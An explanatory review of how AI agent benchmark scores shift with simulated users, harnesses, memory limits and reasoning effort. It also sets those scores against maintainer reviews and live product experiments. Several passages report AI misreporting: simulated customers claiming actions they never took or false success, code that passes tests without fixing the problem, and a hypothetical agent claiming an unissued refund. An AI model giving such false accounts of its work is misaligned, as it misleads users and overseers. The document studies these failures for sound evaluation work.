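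*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score could differ noticeably from the first. When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

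## Experiments that change the simulated user or the agent's software

An agent's score can change even when the tasks are sound and the agent's model stays the same. For example, a different language model might play the customer, or the agent might run in another harness or on a computer with less memory. Researchers measure these effects by changing one part of the test and rerunning it with the same tasks.

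### Swapping the simulated customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and tried four models as the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of attempts when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether the rate was higher because Sonnet 4.5 is better at the role or because it saw the public tasks in training.

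A stronger agent doesn't remove the problem. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the retail tasks, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each model played each customer only once, but luck would rarely produce a 30-point gap over 114 tasks. Two agents' scores on these benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the same model played the customer for both.

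### People in the customer's role

Seshadri and colleagues tested how well a simulated customer predicts an agent's results with people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent had succeeded at it in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, from zero to five. Each participant read the customer's instructions for four tasks and chatted with the agent, and τ-bench's usual program graded the results.

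They measured the simulator's error as

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The overall averages were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated customer, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

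The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks probably explains some of the improvement on the hardest ones. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Some "never" tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them in a second round even with the same simulated customer. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, though that figure comes from only three tasks.

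The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with one simulated customer would have missed. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The simulator was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

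In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then gave the same roles to 31 language models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people or play characters than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

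To compare behavior, they computed a similarity score for each habit:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. For example, 29.0% of human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7 out of 100. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of human messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of about 48. The overall index combines scores like these with the agent's success rates and customers' ratings of it. On this index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

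In one pair of conversations, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an error and tried again with a user ID. When the agent asked which order it was, the person wrote "I am not sure". That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, later confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

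#### Whose mistakes are they?

Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are. The gap in success rates is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because participants also make mistakes that real customers would not. Seshadri and colleagues examined by hand 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers. In the conversations with people, the agent was to blame for 24.5% of the failures and the participant for 62.2%.

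Some of these human errors, such as vague or confusing answers, also happen in real shops. Others happen because participants work from written instructions, which real customers don't have. A participant who misreads them may forget to ask for one of two returns. The verifier then compares the database with the wrong goal and fails the agent.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having a judge model screen the conversations and keeping only those with adequate role-play. The screening may also have removed some of the confusion agents would face in real use. Participants in both studies were acting and had no money of their own at stake, so neither study shows how the agents would do with a real customer waiting for a refund.

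### Which habits affect the score?

Zhou and colleagues suspect that simulated customers make the agent's job easier partly by giving too much information at the start. Jain and Sandhu, who tested this more directly, explicitly told their simulated customers to wait until the agent asked for a fact. In one phone-support task, the customer still opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number.

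Disclosing facts too early was the simulated customer's most common violation, but it had little effect on the score. When it happened, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average and 3.3 points higher in the median comparison. Early disclosure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that agents do better with simulators than with people, though Jain and Sandhu compared simulators only with one another.

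Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful runs, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked fewer questions when the customer had volunteered information. A pass in such a run doesn't show whether the agent would have known to ask for the phone number. Training an agent on these conversations would reward it without giving it much practice at gathering information.

The effect was much larger when simulated customers abandoned their goal, for example by ending the conversation too soon or accepting an outcome that their instructions ruled out. The agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower in these cases. A developer who read only the scores would blame the agent rather than the simulated customers.

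Some simulated customers also invented facts about their surroundings. In the telecoms tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and tools to change its settings. In one run, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent passed anyway. In another, the customer said a picture message had gone through when the last check had failed. An agent that believes such a report has no reason to keep looking for the fault, so it could fail a task it was able to solve.

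The agent's score is a poor way to detect these problems. Of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% contained at least one violation by the customer. On the telecoms tasks, the agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of its conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These violation rates depend on Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote the grading criteria and applied them. A program that checked the telecoms runs without an AI judge found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action. In 23 of these, Claude had passed the customer on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also measure only whether a simulated customer follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a real person. A customer who gives her order number in her first message is realistic,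 even though she breaks the rule.

Instructions to a simulated user can correct one habit while worsening another. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and push back when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues used a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the simulator's error for some of the groups it represented worst.

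### The case for keeping simulators

Zhou and colleagues say simulated customers are still useful because they make experiments fast and repeatable. They are also cheap. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at about 1.75 cents each. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 86.4% at about three times the price.

Zhou and colleagues propose first using simulators to compare many agents, then having people play the customer in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. Agreement among several simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one model, but claims about real users still need to be checked with people.

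This division of work makes sense, but it depends on simulators ranking agents correctly. Neither study with people could test that, because each used only one agent. If simulated customers raise every agent's score by about ten points, they are still a good way to choose between agents. But a cooperative simulator may hide the advantage of an agent that is especially good at drawing information out of vague customers.

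Simulators are less convincing as judges of service. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the customer, human or simulated, to rate the agent. GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people for how human the agent seemed, and also higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People's verdicts often differed from those of τ-bench's grading program. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and they reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. The participants had no answer key, so they could easily have approved a wrong refund, but an agent can also make every required change to the database and still leave the customer dissatisfied.

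### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Lu and colleagues conclude from AlphaEval that the harness matters as much as the model, pointing to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 11 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. Each model ran in both Terminus-2, a harness that works only through the command line, and its own company's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

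They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form treats each score as a sum:

score = benchmark difficulty + effect of the model + effect of the harness + random variation

The model effects covered a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the harness effects' range of 0.087.

Part of this ratio comes from the choice of models, which ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Including a very weak model widens the range across models without changing the harnesses. A sum like this also gives each harness a single average effect, so it can't show that a harness helps one model but hinders another. This experiment never ran Opus in Codex, the combination that did badly in AlphaEval.

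Lu and colleagues' scores also don't fully support their conclusion. Of the five models they ran in more than one harness, the harness made a large difference only to Opus and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ranged from 39.47 in Claude Code to 54.91 in GitHub Copilot, while Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 varied by only about a point each. Within Claude Code, the six models' scores ranged from 39.47 to 64.41, a difference of 24.9 points.

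For ShellBench, the test of everyday assistant tasks, Koc and colleagues ran a more complete set of model and harness combinations, with each of 18 models in all five harnesses.

| Comparison | Range across models (points) | Range across harnesses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 8 models | 45.1 | 8.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, 6 models in Claude Code; 5 models in two or more harnesses | 24.9 | 0.8 to 15.4, depending on the model |
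| Koc and colleagues, 18 models | 47.9 | 8.3 |
| Koc and colleagues, the five highest-scoring models | 7.9 | 9.6 |

Across all 18 models in ShellBench, the median gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a single model's best and worst harnesses was 8.3 points. Among the top five models, the medians were 7.9 and 9.6 points. The two conclusions are therefore compatible. The model matters much more than the harness when choosing between a leading model and a weak one, but the two matter about equally when choosing among the leaders.

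Selecting the top five models guarantees some of this result, because models with similar average scores can't be far apart. Koc and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule for strong models. Chance also accounts for some of the variation across harnesses. Each combination had 900 attempts, so the best and worst of five equally good harnesses could still differ by nearly 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's range of 4.0 points could be mostly chance, but GPT-6.1 Sol's range of 11.5 almost certainly isn't.

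Averaged over the 18 models, the five harnesses' scores were within 2.5 points of each other. Differences were larger for particular pairings of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code and at least 62.4% in each of the other four, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 did well in Claude Code. The top-scoring model therefore depended on the harness. GPT-6 Astra came first in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw.

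The harness can also make a large difference to a strong model on hard tasks. Shi and colleagues selected 82 difficult tasks and ran nine newer models on them. GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks (28.0%) in Codex but only 16 (19.5%) in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code, so GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus when run in Codex but slightly lower when run in Terminus-2. Each pairing of model and harness had only one attempt per task, so differences of one or two tasks mean little.

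Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, and no stage for checking and correcting its work before finishing. It also ran out of time on 42% of attempts, compared with 26% for the other harnesses on the same tasks. However, a more elaborate harness didn't help every model. Kimi K2.6 solved 8.5% of tasks in Terminus-2 for about $33 and 6.1% in Claude Code for about $191.

These experiments can't isolate the feature responsible for the gap, because changing the harness changes the instructions, the tools and the way the software runs all at once. To test whether web access explains the gap, a developer would have to add it to Terminus-2 and change nothing else.

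### Memory and time limits

The agent's computer can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains the 6-point difference that computing resources made on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The engineers first noticed that their scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

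The cause was how their system enforced memory limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the computer. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system shuts it down if it exceeds that limit. The engineers had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end the run. The leaderboard's provider enforced the limits less strictly.

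They then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising memory to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but barely raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With more memory than that, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, fewer crashes would explain less than half of this rise. The rest came from approaches that were impossible with less memory, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

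In one task, the agent had to fit a statistical model. Some agents began by installing a standard set of data science packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the memory limit. A strict limit therefore favors agents that use few resources, while a generous one favors agents that make good use of large resources. The better limit for a test is the one closest to that of the computer on which the agent will work.

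The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. The score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not measure this. It recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and that readers be skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the setups match.

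Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Any change to an agent's resources now requires a new major version and new runs, so that nobody compares scores from different setups by mistake. The generous limit makes comparisons between models cleaner, but the scores are a poor guide to how agents perform under a deadline. An agent that needs seven hours can pass the test and still be useless to an engineer who has to fix an outage within an hour.

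### What a score belongs to

A score applies to the whole configuration tested, which includes the model and its settings, the agent software, the computer and, in customer-service tests, the simulated user. Some organizations already report results by configuration. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, lists Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software.

The model's settings can matter more than the harness. Koc and colleagues ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort, which roughly control how much reasoning the model does before acting. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at the lowest level and 66.4% at the highest. It ranked first at the highest level but fourth when averaged over all three. Identifying the agent behind either result therefore requires the effort setting as well as the model's name.

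Some differences are still large enough to attribute to the model. Across the five harnesses, GPT-6 Luna passed at most 21.3% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed at least 55.4%. But whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher depends on the harness, so a company choosing between them should test both in the software it plans to use.

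## Test scores compared with human review and live product experiments

Suppose a shop tests two refund agents in the software it plans to use. One passes 80% of the tasks and the other passes 70%. The shop still doesn't know whether the first agent will do better with real customers. A test has predictive validity if its scores agree with a result measured outside the test, such as an expert's decision or the outcome of an A/B experiment.

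A developer choosing between two versions of an agent only needs test scores that rank them correctly, but a manager deciding whether to stop checking refunds by hand needs an accurate success rate.

### The "37% gap"

Articles about business agents often put the difference between laboratory and production at 37%. Firstsource's company blog post *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* calls this the "central finding" of a 2025 paper, and the AI Accelerator Institute repeats it as a research result.

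*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a framework that scores agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks but did not compare their results with their performance in production. Mehta cites the 37% figure from an earlier paper from Amazon's cloud business, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), but the reference names the wrong authors.

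Shu and colleagues tested agents on 90 invented scenarios in travel, mortgages and software development. Language models played the user, made up the results of tool calls and judged the outcome. On the 30 software scenarios, a supervisor agent with a team of specialists succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 53% for a single agent with all the tools. This difference of 37 percentage points is almost certainly the origin of the figure. It compares two designs in the same simulation and doesn't measure how either would perform in production.

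Mehta also reports that CLEAR scores predicted 15 experts' ratings of how ready the agents seemed for deployment better than accuracy alone did, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.41. Mehta calls these ratings "production success", but did not record how the agents performed once deployed.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using a month earlier. METR asked whether the people who run the software projects would accept code that passes the benchmark's tests.

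METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The changes came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They could accept a change or ask for revisions, and they gave a reason when they did not accept it.

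#### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree about good code, and the same person may decide differently on another day. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate to correct the results for AI:

corrected acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

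For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the corrected rate is 50%. The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before the correction.

Those two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after correction. So maintainers rejected about 60% of the changes that passed, or a little over 40% after correction. METR describes this share as roughly half.

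The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap is substantial across that range, and it appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may reflect the reviewers as much as the code.

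METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard. The agents' scores still fell by about half, so fussiness over final details can't explain most of the gap.

METR probably overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where an acceptable change had failed the tests. But METR didn't choose those 31 changes at random, and OpenAI's audits found overly strict tests in this benchmark.

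#### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem, though some had no recorded reason. Poor quality includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Failure to fix the problem is more serious, because the change had still passed the automated tests.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed, and maintainers rejected them only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than the Claude models'.

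These differences can change the ranking. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
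| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but level with the oldest model on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and the calculation has to extrapolate. The small differences in the last column therefore mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes last or joint last, so the tests seem better at identifying the best and worst models than at ranking those in between.

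#### One attempt, by older agents

The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, often several times. The human-written changes in the comparison were final versions. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. An agent asked to shorten its code or change its naming style might produce an acceptable version a minute later.

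The study therefore measures how much of an agent's passing work a project could use without sending it back. A team that reviews everything anyway would want to know how long it takes to get from the first attempt to a finished change, which METR suggests measuring in a future study.

The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, though METR told them that the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents because maintainers would normally require tests.

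All five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that newer models were already in use when the study appeared. Developers have since replaced those too. The article also quotes study co-author Joel Becker, who expects even two- to tenfold performance gaps to close fast at the current pace of progress.

The study can't show whether this gap is closing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, which would mean the gap was widening, but the evidence is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release. In scikit-learn the trend went the other way. Epoch AI has also upgraded its harness since METR took the runs. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would therefore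 be a mistake.

### Replayed editing sessions and live users of GitHub Copilot

A maintainer's review is closer to real use than a unit test, but METR's maintainers were still reviewing old problems for a study. Product experiments measure what users do. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) is a rare comparison of offline and online results for many versions of the same product.

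The product suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer can accept, dismiss or ignore each suggestion. It is not a full agent, because its edits take effect only if the programmer accepts them. The methods would carry over to an agent that issues refunds, though the results may not.

#### How the replays work

Several of the offline tests use recordings of editing sessions. In one, called Simulation Tests, software replays a recording up to a chosen moment to restore the state of the programmer's workspace, then prompts the new model for a suggestion. People have labeled possible suggestions for each moment as bad, acceptable or good, and a judge model scores any suggestion they haven't labeled. At some moments, the best response is to avoid a particular unwanted edit.

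Another test, Pseudo-Online Evaluation, adds what the programmer did at the time. In a third of its recorded moments, the programmer accepted an earlier model's suggestion, in another third the programmer rejected it, and in the rest there was no edit. A judge model uses this history to predict whether the programmer would have accepted the new suggestion. The main score is the ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections.

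A replay makes the starting point realistic but can't show how the programmer would have reacted to a suggestion they never saw. The judge has to guess, because the rest of the recorded session followed from the old suggestion.

#### What happened with users

For each A/B experiment, Gong and colleagues randomly selected a small fraction of eligible users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Half got the new version and half kept the current one for 5 to 14 days. The measurements included suggestions accepted and dismissed, and how many accepted characters were still in the file after 30 seconds and five minutes.

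The team wanted to replace three separate models with one, in two phases. They tried 24 versions on users and completed 20 of the experiments. For each phase, they calculated rank correlations between offline scores and online changes. A rank correlation is 1 if the versions' rankings on two measures are the same, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Offline measure | Online measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
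|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Unit tests on short programs with missing code | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |

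Models with higher total scores in Simulation Tests got more dismissals, the opposite of what a developer would want. This is probably because making suggestions raises the total, and a model that makes more of them also annoys people more often. Pseudo-Online Evaluation looks more promising for predicting dismissals, since the correlation has the expected sign in both phases, but it did not predict how much code people kept.

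None of these correlations is statistically significant after adjustment for the number tested. The team calculated more than 30, so one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The 0.84 correlation would have passed if it had been the only one tested.

#### Why a real relation could stay hidden

Each correlation uses only 8 to 10 experiments. With ten, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to pass the 5% threshold, even without the adjustment. If the real correlation were 0.5, which would be quite useful to a developer, the result from ten experiments would fall short of that threshold about 70% of the time.

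The versions that reached users were also much alike, because the team had used the offline tests to choose them. From late in the first phase, the team checked the model every 100 training steps on 19 hand-picked cases. The best versions went through four larger offline tests, then colleagues tried them out, and only those that passed these checks reached an A/B experiment. Similarly, a shop that let only agents with scores between 85% and 90% talk to customers might find no relation between their scores and their success, even though an agent with a score of 40% would have done terribly.

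The 19 cases show the effect. Nine versions from the second phase were scored on them, all within a narrow range, and the scores' rank correlation with characters kept is only 0.06 to 0.13. This weak correlation is no reason to drop the test, which the team uses to reject versions with known faults. The rejected versions have no online results, so those rejections can't be checked against live use.

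A third difficulty is that the editor's software changed along with the model. In one experiment, the final model increased dismissals by 12.24% compared with the existing system. With four changes to how the editor requests and displays suggestions, the same model reduced them by 10.06%. An offline test that scores only the model's text would give both versions the same result.

The correlations therefore neither validate the offline tests nor show that they are useless. During the first phase, colleagues who tried the product noticed a problem that both the offline tests of the time and the A/B experiments had missed. The model sometimes inserted correct code a line or more away from where it belonged. The team created the 19 cases partly in response.

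### Predicting engagement with a conversational assistant

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement at Meta. They wanted to predict how a change to a conversational AI assistant would affect user engagement over seven days in an A/B experiment. The assistant can use tools and hold long conversations, but the main offline test scores only its next response.

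To make the prediction, Li, Nath and colleagues first trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Each new version of the assistant then answers the same 4,832 prompts, taken from real conversations, and the classifier scores the answers. The raw difference is the new version's average score minus the current version's.

Finally, a formula fitted to earlier experiments converts this difference into a predicted change in engagement. The formula is a weighted sum of four quantities known before the experiment, including the raw difference and whether the new version's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The whole procedure, called the proxy, also has a margin of error. If the margin includes zero, the proxy doesn't predict whether engagement will rise or fall.

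They froze the formula and then compared its predictions with the results of later experiments. The main test covers 113 comparisons between a new version and its control, drawn from eight A/B experiments. In 68 of these comparisons, the experiment found a clear effect on engagement.

| Result over 113 comparisons | Classifier score alone | Full proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted an effect in one direction | 72 | 75 |
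| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Predicted an effect, but the experiment found no clear one | 17 | 17 |
| Made no prediction, but there was a clear effect | 13 | 10 |
| F1 score | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The F1 score combines false alarms and missed effects:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + clear effects)

The full proxy's F1 score is 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. None of its 75 predictions were in the wrong direction, but 17 were still mistakes because there was no clear effect. The comparisons are not independent, because several versions in one experiment can share a control group. If each experiment counts equally, the F1 score falls to 63.0%, partly because three of the eight experiments contain only one comparison.

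#### What made the proxy work

Most of the improvement comes from the capability tier. In the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers, the classifier alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the full proxy was right 33 times. The full proxy's F1 score was 97.1%, compared with 3.0% for the classifier alone. In the 22 such comparisons from an earlier batch of five experiments, the classifier was wrong every time, and the tier alone was enough to correct the direction.

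Within a tier, the proxy's advantage over the classifier alone almost disappears. Over 78 comparisons, the proxy's F1 score was 66.7% and the classifier's was 63.0%, a difference that could be chance. Both were still informative, and neither predicted an effect in the wrong direction. But in the earlier batch, the full proxy predicted 12 effects within a tier, and none matched a clear effect in the experiment. This matters because Meta mostly uses the proxy to choose between training checkpoints and system prompts, which usually means comparing versions within a tier.

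Letting the classifier abstain also reduces wrong-direction predictions. On an older set of 286 comparisons, it made 18 when it had to choose a direction every time, eight when it could abstain, and two with the full formula.

Much of the difference from Copilot seems to come from fitting the formula to past experiments, whereas the Copilot team looked for correlations with scores designed for other purposes. Meta also used five other offline evaluators, a mix of judge models and rule-based checks. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the best of them had an F1 score of 46.7%, compared with 72.4% for a version of the new proxy. These figures are approximate because Li, Nath and colleagues had to reconstruct the results of two evaluators, including the best one, from screenshots. Still, a judge model can give sensible-looking grades and predict users' behavior poorly.

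They also tested whether longer simulated conversations improve the predictions. Scoring 250 carefully chosen conversations, each continued for three turns with a simulated user, gave an F1 score of 79.8%. Scoring one response in each of 5,000 conversations gave 77.6% and cost five times as much. However, they chose the settings on the same data they used to measure the gain. On a broader set of experiments, the gain from three extra turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

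#### Engagement is a narrow target

The proxy made its predictions before users saw the new versions, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results. But Li, Nath and colleagues chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were known. They also had data only from completed experiments, so they can't tell how often the proxy would discard a version that users would have liked. They recommend using it to choose which versions to test first, while still using A/B experiments and human review to decide what to release.

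High engagement can also mean that something went wrong. The classifier learns from whether people come back within six hours, whatever their reason. If an agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way without having issued it, she may return that afternoon to complain, and the training data would count her return as a success.

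## Replaying production conversations with an unreleased model

Meta's proxy predicts whether users will come back, but a developer also needs to know how often a new model will do something harmful or dishonest. An A/B experiment can measure this only by exposing users to that behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI uses before a release instead. OpenAI gives the unreleased model conversations that people had with an earlier model and counts how often the new model's replies contain misbehavior.

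### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the unreleased model X and the earlier model Y. The method has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and removes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
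4. The developers fix the grading instructions for each category, and a judge model counts how often each kind of misbehavior occurs.
5. After the release, the same judge grades real conversations with X, and the developers compare the two rates.

For a category c, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The left side is the rate of misbehavior when X replies to conversations that began with Y. The right side is the rate when people use X.

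For example, a shop might replay the opening of a conversation in which a customer complains about a missing refund, the old agent asks for an order number and the customer answers. The new agent would write only the next message. The judge might then check whether that message claims a refund that the agent never issued.

The Copilot team's replays needed a judge to guess whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion. Deployment Simulation avoids that guess because the judge grades only the model's reply. The method can miss problems that develop over several turns, although simulating longer conversations brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues.

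### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main tests use about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI's software removed identifying information first. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it represents ordinary chat better than office work.

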